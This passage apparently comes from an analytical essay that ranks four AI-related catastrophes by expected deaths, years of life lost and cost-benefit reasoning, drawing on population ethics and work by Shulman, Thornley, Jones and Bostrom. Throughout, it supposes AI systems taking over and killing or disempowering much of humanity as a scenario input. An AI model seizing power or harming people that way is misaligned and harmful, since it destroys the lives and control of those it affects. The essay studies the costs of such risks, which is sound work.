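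Wide views can also change the order of the two sources that do the most damage to the long-run future. In the running example, AI takeover destroys 90 percent of the future's value if it happens. Takeover has a 25 percent chance of causing extinction, so if extinction destroys all of that value, it accounts for 25 of the 90 points, which do not count under a wide view. Multiplying the remaining 65 points by the 1 percent probability of takeover gives an expected loss of 0.65 percent, slightly more than the 0.6 percent for a seizure of power. But if more than 5 of the 65 points come from there being fewer people, rather than from people living worse lives, the seizure of power ranks first.

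### Does a child born in 2035 count?

The strict present-generation valuation does not count a child born in 2035, so that child's death in a 2040 pandemic would add nothing to the loss. Probably few people who say they care about "people alive today" mean to exclude that child. At about 130 million births a year, the valuation would exclude more than a billion people by the end of 2035.

Suppose a child born in 2035 would die in a pandemic in 2040. If only necessary people count, meaning people who exist in every outcome being compared, then whether the child's death counts depends on the comparison. When comparing policies, it may not count, because a policy adopted now could change who is born by 2035, and the child may exist under only one of the policies. A ranking of risks compares a world where the pandemic happens with one where it doesn't. The pandemic cannot change who was born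 five years earlier, so the child exists in both worlds and the death counts.

This suggests that a more sensible cut-off is to count everyone alive when the catastrophe begins, roughly as the Forecasting Research Institute did in its survey. If all four sources of risk would cause a catastrophe in the same year, changing the cut-off would raise their death tolls by about the same proportion and would not change their order. The change matters more if the pandemic is most likely around 2030 and takeover around 2070, by which time many people alive today will have died of other causes.

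The later cut-off is harder to justify, though. If someone born in 2060 counts when AI systems kill them in 2070, it is unclear why someone born in 2071 shouldn't count when the same systems keep them in misery. One could answer that the first person would have existed anyway, but then being alive now is no longer the reason for counting people. On an asymmetric view, the second person counts too.

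### The case for neutrality

Most of these views rest on an intuition of neutrality, which the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up as being "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If a couple decides not to have a child who would have been happy, nobody is worse off, and most people think the couple has done nothing wrong.

The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that whether a moral principle is justifiable depends only on individuals' reasons for objecting to it, as Beard and Kaczmarek (2020) explain in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*. It is hard to see how someone who never exists could have such a reason.

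Neutrality also means that creating happy people cannot make up for harming people who already exist. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, imagines holding a kitten and leaving it to suffer. Creating another happy kitten would not make up for this, and neither would creating twenty. On the total view, creating enough happy lives could in principle make up for almost any harm. Thomas calculates that, on this view, replacing a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction with the same chance of 10²⁰ good lives would justify destroying the wellbeing of all eight billion people alive, ten times over. Many people would rather doubt the total view than accept this.

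### The inconsistencies that critics find

The philosopher John Broome argues against neutrality, the view that creating a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. Suppose we can leave Ann out of the world, create her with a life worth 50, or create her with a life worth 80, and nobody else is affected. If neutrality is true, leaving Ann out is as good as creating her at either level. It follows that 50 is as good as 80, even though 80 is better for Ann and worse for nobody.

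Roberts responds that adding a happy person is neutral only if no available outcome would be better for that person. If Ann could have been created at 80, creating her at 50 is therefore worse than not creating her. This removes the contradiction, but it makes the value of Ann's life depend on an option that nobody took.

Another response is that a world with Ann and a world without her are not precisely comparable. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) discusses Broome's reply, the "greediness objection". If adding people makes an outcome neither better, nor worse, nor equally good, it can also stop a real harm from making the outcome worse. For example, a war that would otherwise make the world worse could stop counting as worse if it also caused a baby boom.

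Thornley tries to catch every person-affecting view in a dilemma. For narrow views, which permit creating Amy at 1 instead of Bobby at 100, Thornley adds the option of creating both at 10. Narrow views then have three possible answers:

- *Creating Amy alone is still permissible.* But creating both would be better for Amy and would also give Bobby a good life.
- *Creating both is permissible.* But compared with creating Bobby alone, this cuts Bobby's welfare from 100 to 10 in order to add someone with a mediocre life.
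- *Only creating Bobby alone is permissible.* But then a new option that is itself wrong has made it wrong to create Amy alone, which was permissible before. Thornley compares this to a diner who orders apple pie over blueberry, hears that there is also cherry, and switches to blueberry.

For wide views, Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the first creates Amy with a welfare of 1, and pulling the second prevents the existence of Bobby, who would have a welfare of 100. If the levers are tied together, pulling them is wrong on a wide view, because it creates the worse-off person instead of the better-off one. If they are separate, pulling the first seems fine, since Bobby can still exist, and pulling the second also seems fine, since we needn't create happy people. But pulling both has the same outcome as pulling the tied levers. A defender of wide views has to hold that creating Amy was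 wrong after all, that we must create Bobby if we have already created Amy, or that tying the levers makes a moral difference even though it doesn't matter to Amy or Bobby.

These are serious drawbacks, but many philosophers have accepted one or another of them. A related problem affects ranking more directly. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first, Adam lives alone at welfare level 100. In the second, he lives with two others and everyone is at 105. In the third, he lives with the same two people, but he is at 95 and they are at 125. Thomas shows that, on an asymmetric view, the second outcome can be better than the first, the third better than the second, and the first better than the third. No set of scores can represent this cycle, and calculating expected loss requires a score for every outcome. One can still compare each catastrophe with the same world without it, but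 the resulting losses may not form a single ranking.

### Wilkinson's impossibility results

Wilkinson argues against the view that benefiting the far future could never be better than benefiting people alive now, however many future people there are. The simplest version of the argument has one present person and two future people. Improving the future changes who is born, so it replaces both future people with others.

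| | Present person | Future person A | Future person B | Future person C | Future person D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great present, okay future | great | okay | okay | – | – |
| Okay present, great future | okay | – | – | great | great |
| Rearranged | great | great | okay | – | – |

The second and third rows each contain two great lives and one okay life. If it makes no difference *who* has which life, these two rows are equally good. The third row has the same people as the first and is better for person A and worse for nobody, so it is better. If "better than" is transitive, like "taller than", the second row is also better than the first, so the great future is the better one.

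Defenders of person-affecting views will reply that it does matter who has which life. Wilkinson's next result drops the premise that it doesn't, and assumes only that any two outcomes with equally many people are comparable. Wilkinson arranges three outcomes in a circle so that each differs from the next in much the same way as the great present differs from the great future. If the great future is never better than the great present, all three outcomes must be equally good. Wilkinson then improves one person's life in one of them, which should make that outcome better, so the three can no longer all be equally good.

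Further results cover risky choices, since attempts to help the far future usually have a low chance of success. Anyone who denies that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of an enormously better future could be worth more than a sure benefit to people today has to reject one of several plausible principles. For example, they might have to turn down arbitrarily large gains for everyone to avoid an arbitrarily small drop in the chance of success. Wilkinson extends the results to extinction by also assuming that if an outcome would be an improvement, adding a person with an excellent life does not change that.

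The results count most strongly against ignoring a tyranny on the grounds that everyone born under it has a life worth living. They do not show that the far future matters most in practice, because that also depends on how many people there will be and whether anyone can help them. They also do not affect a health ministry that has a legal duty to its living citizens and makes no claim about which outcomes are best overall.

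### Is extinction bad in itself?

The dispute between Melinda Roberts and Jeff McMahan concerns extinction more directly. McMahan holds that human extinction would be the worst outcome that is practically possible, and tests the idea with a pill that the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined. If everyone takes it, all existing people have better lives but nobody can have children. McMahan thinks this would make the world worse. Since the pill benefits everyone who exists, the reason must involve the people who would otherwise have lived.

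Roberts agrees that merely possible people matter, and even that a happy person gains by existing. But Roberts distinguishes between people and their losses, and counts a loss against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists in that outcome. The people the pill prevents from existing do lose something, but they lose it in a world where they never live, so the loss does not make that world worse.

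One of McMahan's two main arguments against this kind of asymmetry is that if misery is a reason not to create a child, happiness should be a reason to create one. Roberts answers that a miserable child suffers a loss in a world where the child exists, while a child who would have been happy but is never born does not.

McMahan's other argument concerns settling a distant planet where most people would have good lives and a smaller number would have terrible ones. If the good lives count for nothing, the terrible ones seem to make settlement wrong. Roberts thinks settlement is permissible because each possible settler has a good chance of a good life, just as a parent may sometimes take a gamble for a child's benefit. But Roberts also accepts that if some settlers are miserable, the settled world is worse than the empty one. This is a problem for ranking risks, because a ranking compares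 outcomes, not the permissibility of choices. Any long human future will probably include some miserable people, so by the same reasoning extinction could count as an improvement, setting aside the deaths of people alive now.

McMahan's position also has a difficulty, which he acknowledges in a passage Roberts quotes. If the reason to create happy people is weak, extinction is less bad than many of us believe, but if it is strong, people have a duty to have children far more often than most would accept. Roberts shows that McMahan has not yet explained why extinction is so bad, but does not show that McMahan is wrong to think it is.

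### Reasons that need no future people

Someone can think extinction is especially bad without counting the happiness of people who never exist. Mogensen's *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* points out that billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct. Without extinction, others will outlive them, and philosophers disagree about why that matters.

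Frick answers that humanity has *final value*, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to such a thing is to preserve it. We might want to save an ancient forest without thinking we should plant as many trees as possible. In the same way, we could want humanity to continue without wanting as many happy people as possible.

In *Unfinished Business* (2023), Knutzen argues that extinction would leave important business undone. As Masny (2025) summarises the argument in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, further cultural developments would make human history more collectively meaningful, and premature extinction would prevent this. Masny objects that if a meaningful history is like a meaningful life, our reasons to prevent extinction differ substantially from those Knutzen describes. If Knutzen is right, the argument also applies to a permanent dictatorship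 that stopped cultural change while its subjects survived.

Samuel Scheffler argues that many of the things living people do, such as looking for a cure for cancer or keeping a tradition going, make much less sense if nobody will come after them. On this account, the prospect of extinction harms living people even if it shortens none of their lives, so even a valuation that counts only people alive today can include part of the loss of future generations.

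These reasons also weaken one argument against the asymmetric view. Knutsson discusses a group whose language and natural area will survive only if the group has children. We may prefer the outcome with children because we care about languages and nature, not because we think happy lives are worth creating.

It is hard to say how much weight such reasons deserve, but we can calculate how much they would need in order to change the ranking. In the running example, AI takeover has a 0.25 percent chance of happening and causing extinction, and the pandemic has a 0.01 percent chance. Takeover has 40 million fewer expected deaths, so it ranks above the pandemic only if the end of humanity, apart from the deaths it involves, is at least as bad as about 17 billion further deaths, roughly twice the number of people now alive.

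## Counting deaths among people alive today

The simplest present-generation valuation counts only how many of the people alive now an event would kill. It leaves out everything short of death that could happen to them. With 8 billion people, the running example gives these expected deaths:

| Source | Probability × share killed | Expected deaths | Average person's risk of dying this way |
|---|---|---|---|
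| AI-assisted pandemic | 10% × 10% | 80 million | 1 in 100 |
| AI takeover | 1% × 50% | 40 million | 1 in 200 |
| AI-triggered war | 1% × 20% | 16 million | 1 in 500 |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | 2% × 1% | 1.6 million | 1 in 5,000 |

A takeover would kill five times as many people as the pandemic, but the pandemic ranks first because it is ten times as likely. The order would reverse if a takeover were more than twice as likely as assumed. Measured by expected deaths, a 10 percent chance of losing a tenth of humanity is as bad as a 1 percent chance of losing everyone. Fairly likely events that kill a fraction of the population can therefore rank above much deadlier but less likely ones.

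When only deaths are counted, killing everyone is also just 1 percent or so worse than killing 99 percent of people, with 8 billion deaths instead of 7.92 billion. Someone who counts only deaths would rather remove a 2 percent chance that 99 percent of people die (158 million expected deaths) than a 1.9 percent chance of extinction (152 million). Extinction accounts for half of the 40 million expected deaths from takeover only because it kills so many people at once. If a discovery ruled out extinction but a takeover still killed half of humanity on average, the expected deaths would still be 40 million.

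A seizure of power ranks last by a wide margin when counting deaths among people alive today. A bloodless seizure would score zero even if billions of those people spent the rest of their lives under a dictator.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Governments often use the *value of a statistical life* to decide how much to pay for a lower risk of death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,180 to remove it. Together they would pay $11.8 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $11.8 million. Economists estimate this value by asking people what they would pay, or by looking at what they spend on things like bike helmets and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs.

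Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* applies this method to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations don't matter. Their case does not rely on Thornley's arguments against person-affecting views, discussed earlier.

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their probabilities for the next hundred years mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is:

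1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

That is about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is spread evenly over ten decades. The world's population will be below 9 billion until 2035, so a catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine. The average American's risk of dying in one over the next decade is therefore about 1 percent, after a small allowance for people who would die of something else first. Shulman and Thornley call this about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident, but it is closer to eight times based on the 41,000 road deaths a year they cite.

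The arithmetic is fine, but some of the inputs don't quite match the definition. Ord's 10 percent is for *existential* catastrophe from AI, which could leave most people alive but powerless. If only half of these catastrophes killed 5 billion people, the average American's risk would fall to about 0.7 percent. Shulman and Thornley also assume that every full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion, partly because of an estimate that famine after a war between the United States and Russia would kill an expected 5.5 billion. Shulman's own estimate is lower, and even if the average were above 5 billion, some wars would kill fewer.

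Other simplifications make the 1 percent too low. Extinction would kill everyone, and Ord's pandemic figure leaves out pandemics that kill 5 billion people but that humanity recovers from. Ord's AI figure also assumes only a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2120. If it arrives much sooner, the total risk and the share of it that falls in this decade would both be higher.

### From 181,500 lives to $646 billion

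None of these problems affects the main result much, because the 1 percent is not an input to it. The cost-benefit calculation starts from a *reduction* in risk. Shulman and Thornley propose a programme of measures, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to lower the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points:

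1. Each American's risk of death falls by 0.1 × 5/9, or about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation (183,000 without rounding).
3. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in the US Department of Transportation's range for 2021, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes at the end of the decade, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces this to $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰, or $646 billion.

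The programme would cost less than $400 billion, so it passes. That is about $1,200 per American for a benefit of about $1,960.

Shulman and Thornley then check whether the programme is worth its cost for people already alive. They calculate that people alive in 2025 would receive about 80 percent of the years of American life saved by preventing a catastrophe in 2035. Eighty percent of $646 billion is $517 billion, still more than the cost. This step mixes two methods, since the $646 billion values each life equally regardless of age, while the 80 percent is a share of years. Children born after 2025 would have more years left than most people but would make up only about a tenth of the population in 2035, so people alive in 2025 would account for closer to 90 percent of the lives saved. Using the share of years therefore makes the estimate more cautious.

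The value of a life and the discount rate are cautious too. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million, twice the figure in step 3. The result depends most on the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. The programme breaks even at about 0.06, so if it achieves half the reduction Shulman and Thornley expect, its costs exceed its benefits even with their other inputs unchanged.

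| Change to the calculation | Benefit of the programme (cost: under $400 billion) |
|---|---|
| None | $646 billion |
| Count only people alive in 2025 | $517 billion |
| Discount at 3 percent instead of 7 | $945 billion |
| Value a life at $14.2 million | $1.31 trillion |
| Halve the reduction in risk | $323 billion |
| Value each healthy year of life at $100,000 | $412 billion |
| Value each healthy year at $100,000 and count only people alive in 2025 | about $330 billion |

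Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge set of worlds that match ours in everything we know but differ in what we are uncertain about. They claim that the programme would prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, and call this "a low bar". The claim seems plausible if the overall risk is 1.85 percent, since the programme would need to remove only about a twentieth of it. But someone who thinks the overall risk is 0.05 percent has to reject the claim, because even removing all of that risk would not be enough. Shulman and Thornley's own best guess is a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, which gives much better returns but would mean removing more than a quarter of the risk they estimate.

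The result also supports few conclusions about AI in particular, because about $300 billion of the roughly $320 billion of costs that Shulman and Thornley itemise is for preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion, although AI accounts for more than half of the risk on Ord's figures. On the same valuation, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it had about a 1 in 65,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The $300 billion for pandemics would need about a 1 in 2,200 chance, unless it also had other benefits.

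Shulman and Thornley's programme has other benefits that the 5-billion-death threshold leaves out. In the running example, the pandemic kills 800 million people on average, far fewer than their definition of a global catastrophe requires. Counting only disasters that kill at least 5 billion people would leave out most of the deaths that put the pandemic first. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that their programme would also prevent smaller disasters, and they base a second argument on this.

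### An argument from COVID-19

The second argument relies only on a kind of disaster that has happened before. Pandemics about as bad as COVID-19 have happened roughly once a century, so the risk is about 1 percent a year. One estimate of the total cost of COVID-19 to the United States is $16 trillion. Reducing the yearly risk by a fifth, from 1 percent to 0.8 percent, is then worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year. The pandemic part of the programme would cost about $30 billion a year.

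The margin is thin, but the $16 trillion estimate is probably too low. It dates from October 2020 and was based on 625,000 American deaths. The confirmed toll has since passed 1.2 million, and valued at $14.2 million each, those deaths alone come to $17 trillion. The assumed frequency of one pandemic a century is less reliable, because it is a guess from very few cases. If the true rate were one every two centuries, a one-fifth reduction would be worth only $16 billion a year.

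For pandemics, this argument is more convincing than the first because it rests on something that has already happened. It doesn't extend to AI takeover, which has no smaller precedent to count.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

Jones (2025) also sets future generations aside in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, but asks how much spending would be best instead of testing one programme. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts from the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

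In the model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. Spending more leaves less to enjoy now but raises the chance of living to enjoy the future. If the person spends x, the risk is:

risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how effective spending is. In the baseline case the risk is 1 percent, it arrives after ten years, and half of it is removable. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. Jones values the rest of an average American's life at 180 years of consumption, and reduces this somewhat because people will be ten years older when the risk arrives.

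In the model, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with different inputs, the best amount averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is zero in about a third of them, typically because the risk is very small or spending does little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

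But the numbers in the March 2025 version of the paper are inconsistent. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years of income, or $88,000 using Jones's figure of $56,000 for yearly consumption per person. Lowering the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million per life. The model appears to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

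If one counts all ten years of cost and changes nothing else, the best amount in the baseline case is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile when the risk exceeds about 2.4 percent, and at 5 percent the best amount is about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question, though some of that risk may lie more than ten years away. Large spending could still be right, but a 1 percent risk does not justify it on Jones's baseline assumptions.

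Shulman and Thornley reach a favourable result at a similar level of risk because they are far more optimistic about how much spending can reduce it. On Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to achieve a reduction of at least 0.1 percentage points, over twenty times as much, although mostly by preventing pandemics. Neither figure is based on the measured effects of past spending.

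The model doesn't rank sources of risk either. Gilson mentions two routes to extinction, an engineered virus and a misaligned AI, and the model combines them into one probability. If only deaths are counted, it would not matter that the outcome is extinction. A 1 percent chance that everyone dies gives the average person the same risk of death as the pandemic in the running example, so removing either risk would be worth the same amount.

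### Lives or years of life

Counting deaths treats an 80-year-old's death as equal to a child's. Counting *life-years*, the years each victim would otherwise have lived, gives the child's death much more weight. In the running example, the pandemic has twice as many expected deaths as takeover, so it falls to second place if its victims lose, on average, less than half as many years as takeover's victims. That could easily happen with a disease that mostly killed old people, as COVID-19 did. An engineered pathogen might also kill many young people, and then the pandemic would stay first.

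At $100,000 per healthy year of life, Shulman and Thornley's programme is worth $412 billion, barely more than its cost ceiling of $400 billion. If one also counts only people alive in 2025, the benefit falls to about $330 billion, which is below the ceiling and just above the itemised costs. Their claim that the programme is "well worth it" for people alive today therefore depends on valuing lives rather than years, a larger reduction in risk, or a higher value per year. They note that the $50,000 threshold often cited in the United States would exceed $100,000 if updated for inflation and economic growth since 1995.

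US agencies mostly use one value for a life at any age. The Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, but withdrew it in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reports that the Environmental Protection Agency no longer puts a monetary value on the deaths that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, because it considers its past estimates too uncertain. Estimates for AI catastrophes are far more uncertain than those for air pollution, but leaving the deaths out of a cost-benefit analysis amounts to valuing them at zero.

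Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, argues that the US government should require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. This could improve estimates of the damage, but it would not show how much a safety programme reduces the risk.

### How much later deaths count

Discounting makes a benefit count for less the later it comes, and the choice of rate is a matter of policy as well as economics. The White House lowered the rate for federal analyses to 2 percent in 2023, according to Columbia Law School's *Office of Management and Budget (OMB) Revisions to Circular A-4*. The government rescinded this guidance in January 2025 and returned to the 2003 version, according to Cordes (2026) in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. Cordes, who reviewed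 the 2023 draft, had suggested a default of about 3 percent, with a low value of 2 percent and a high value of 4 or 5 percent.

The discount rate can change the order of the four catastrophes only if they would happen in different years. Suppose takeover has a 3 percent probability, and so 120 million expected deaths, but would come twenty years after the pandemic, which has 80 million. Discounted to the year of the pandemic, takeover's expected deaths count as 81 million at a 2 percent rate and 31 million at 7 percent. Takeover narrowly ranks first at the lower rate and falls far behind the pandemic at the higher one.

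A high discount rate makes more sense for money than for deaths. A government that invests a dollar today may have several to spend on safety in twenty years, so the timing of costs matters. But that gives us no reason to think a death in 2046 is only a quarter as bad as one in 2026. People who die later lose fewer years of life, but a count of life-years already includes that.

### One country or the world

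The 181,500 lives in Shulman and Thornley's calculation are all American. Reducing the risk of an event that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, so the American lives are less than 4 percent of the total. Counting only American lives follows the restored US guidance, under which, according to Cordes, agencies should focus on citizens and residents and report effects abroad separately. Cordes also notes research suggesting that Americans will pay something for environmental benefits to people in other countries, but less than for the same benefits at home.

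A measure that is too expensive for one country may be worthwhile for several together. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion programme that lowers the global risk by 0.1 percentage points. The United States would lose by paying for it alone, on their cautious figures, but a group of countries could split the cost and all gain.

The ranking can also differ between countries. If each source in the running example killed the same share of people everywhere, expected American deaths would be 3.3 million from the pandemic, 1.65 million from takeover and 0.66 million from the war. But a war between nuclear powers might well involve the United States. If it killed 60 percent of Americans while still killing 20 percent of people worldwide, expected American deaths from it would rise to about 2 million, and the war would rank above takeover for the US government but below it for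 the world.

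## Counting the benefits that existing people would lose

A count of deaths leaves out the years of life that survivors could lose. Suppose AI systems take power in 2040 and leave half of humanity alive, and that the same technology, under human control, would have cured most diseases and stopped ageing. A survivor who lives another 40 years has then lost centuries of life, even if they live as long as they would have had nobody built advanced AI.

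A catastrophe's *baseline* is the world we compare it with, and the right baseline depends on the decision being made. Someone deciding whether humanity should build advanced AI should compare an AI takeover with a world that never builds it. Someone who assumes that companies will build it anyway, and is choosing which risk to reduce, should ask what would happen if that risk went away. If the risk of takeover went away, AI might well give existing people much longer and better lives.

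### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when people alive today should want someone to launch superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. His earlier work helped to found longtermism, but this paper deliberately leaves out future generations. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, while other writers have compared it to Russian roulette. He chooses surgery because about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will die within decades.

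The simplest version of the model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never launching it. Without it, people have an average of 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the rate for healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, and 1 ÷ 0.0007 is about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when:

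(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 97%

The general formula allows for other death rates and for changes in how good life is:

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀)

Here m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the value of a year of life before and after. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33 percent. If it also made each year twice as good, the threshold would be 67 percent.

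The 97 percent figure is the risk at which launching now and never launching give the same average lifespan. At a 96 percent risk, launching raises the average from 40 years to 56, but that average combines a 96 percent chance of dying at once with a 4 percent chance of a very long life. In discussion with readers, Bostrom said it would be misleading to describe risks of up to 97 percent as acceptable, because the simple model leaves out too much.

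Comparing an immediate launch only with never launching leaves out the option of waiting. If a five-year delay cut the risk from 96 to 48 percent, average life expectancy would be about 650 years, so launching immediately would be far worse than waiting, even though it beats never launching.

The 97 percent is also a probability of death, not of takeover. Bostrom adds that the highest tolerable probability of *misaligned* superintelligence could be 100 percent, since people might survive it. But if a takeover killed half of humanity, the other half would have to live more than another 80 years on average for a certain takeover to be better than having no superintelligence. If they lived an ordinary 40 more years, the highest tolerable probability would be 98.6 percent.

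### How much are the extra centuries worth?

In the simple model, a year of life in the 30th century is worth as much as next year. Bostrom relaxes this assumption in two ways. He discounts later years, by 3 percent a year in the main case, because people may care less about them. He also gives extra years diminishing value, so that ten more years matter more to someone who would otherwise live 30 years than to someone who would otherwise live 1,390. Drawing on research in health economics, he makes the value of a life proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, so a 1,400-year life is worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year one instead of 35 times.

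Putting these values into the choice between launching now and never gives the following thresholds:

| Life after a successful launch | Risk of death at which launching now and never launching are equally good |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% |
| 1,400 years, with diminishing value | 93% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% |
| Discounted, but each year is twice as good | 72% |
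| Discounted, twice as good and with diminishing value | 61% |

Discounting makes the most difference. At 3 percent a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years are worth about 18. Someone who discounts the future therefore has much less to gain from superintelligence, unless it also makes life better soon.

Some people would go further and say that a person who has reached about 70 has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and thinks it confuses age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with it. He cites Tsevat and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 or over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two thirds would give up at most a month. This is good evidence that old people value the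 years they have left, though we can infer little from it about whether anyone would value living past 700.

### Could the far future matter to people alive now?

In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen ask whether most of what is at stake for a person alive today could lie more than a hundred years away. They first consider medicine that stops ageing. In 2019, about 0.13 percent of Americans aged 30 died within a year. If that risk never rose, life expectancy would be 1 ÷ 0.0013, or about 770 years. This is lower than Bostrom's figure because it assumes a death rate almost twice as high. The estimate leaves out wars and global catastrophes.

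A person who stops ageing can expect to live about 94 of the next hundred years and about 676 years after that. Without new medicine, a 30-year-old American can expect another 50 years, which Gustafsson and Kosonen count as falling entirely within the next hundred. If q is the probability that anti-ageing medicine works for this person, most of their expected years come after the next century when:

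676q > 94q + 50(1 − q), or q > 8%

They call the resulting position *weak prudential longtermism*. An 8 percent chance of anti-ageing medicine is enough to support it, because at that probability most of a person's expected years are far in the future. This figure isn't comparable with Bostrom's 97 percent, since it doesn't measure how much risk the person should take to get those years.

Gustafsson and Kosonen also defend a strong version, which says that the years after the next century outweigh the earlier ones by at least 10,000 to one. Anti-ageing medicine alone could achieve this only if the yearly risk of death fell to about one in a million, so they turn to *uploading*, scanning a brain and simulating it on a computer. A single very long simulation would not be enough either, because it would gradually lose its memories of the original person. If psychological continuity is what matters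 in survival, the original person would have less and less reason to care about it.

But a computer could run many copies of a person. Suppose one copy would live for four happy years. Adding a second that lives for one year seems no worse for the person, and giving each three years instead seems better, because the total rises from five years to six. So two copies with three years each would be better than one with four. If this reasoning is right, uploading becomes more valuable to a living person as the number of copies grows, and even a small chance of success could outweigh everything else in that person's future.

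This second argument works only if the simulations are conscious, the relation that matters in survival can hold between a person and many copies at once, and the value of the copies' lives can be added together. Someone who rejects any of these assumptions can still accept the first argument, from anti-ageing medicine.

One published reply to prudential longtermism is that it gives people no reason to act differently now. They will find out within a normal lifespan whether they will live for centuries, so they can put off planning for the year 3000. They lose little by waiting, whereas living as if they had a thousand years could waste the only decades they get. This argument is convincing for savings and careers but much less so for AI risk, because someone killed in a takeover in 2040 can't reconsider in 2100, and the reply includes an exception for death and irreversible injury.

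The reply also objects to the name, on the grounds that somebody who funds research on ageing is trying to survive this century, which people have always wanted to do. That seems right, and it means a strict present-generation valuation can include these benefits without any new concern for the far future.

### The four sources in years of life

The running example needs three more assumptions to include lost benefits. First, good AI would otherwise arrive in time for everyone now alive and give each of them 1,400 more years of life. Second, people who survive a takeover live only 40 more years, so each loses 1,360. Third, a regime that seizes power withholds 20 percent of that 1,360-year gain from everyone it doesn't kill, so each of them loses 272 years.

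The average loss per person is then:

- **Pandemic:** 10% × 10% × 1,400 = 14.0 years
- **Takeover:** 1% × (50% × 1,400 + 50% × 1,360) = 13.8 years
- **Seizure of power:** 2% × (1% × 1,400 + 99% × 272) = 5.7 years
- **War:** 1% × 20% × 1,400 = 2.8 years

The next table compares these results with the loss measured against a baseline without advanced AI, in which everyone who dies loses 40 years and survivors lose nothing. The last column discounts the years at 3 percent.

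| Source | Years lost compared with no advanced AI | Years lost compared with AI going well | The same, discounted at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted pandemic | 0.40 | 14.0 | 0.33 |
| AI takeover | 0.20 | 13.8 | 0.23 |
| AI-enabled seizure of power | 0.008 | 5.7 | 0.063 |
| AI-triggered war | 0.08 | 2.8 | 0.065 |

Takeover is half as bad as the pandemic when both are compared with a world without advanced AI, as it is when one counts deaths, but the two nearly tie when compared with AI going well. Takeover would then rank first if its probability rose from 1 percent to 1.02 percent, whereas by deaths its probability would have to exceed 2 percent. The seizure of power moves from last place to third because nearly everyone would lose something from it, while only the war's victims would lose from the war.

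The seizure ranks above the war if the regime withholds more than about 9 percent of the gain, and above the pandemic if it withholds more than about 51 percent. A dictator who banned elections but let everyone have the new medicine would withhold no years of life, so one would have to lower the value of each year to count the loss of freedom.

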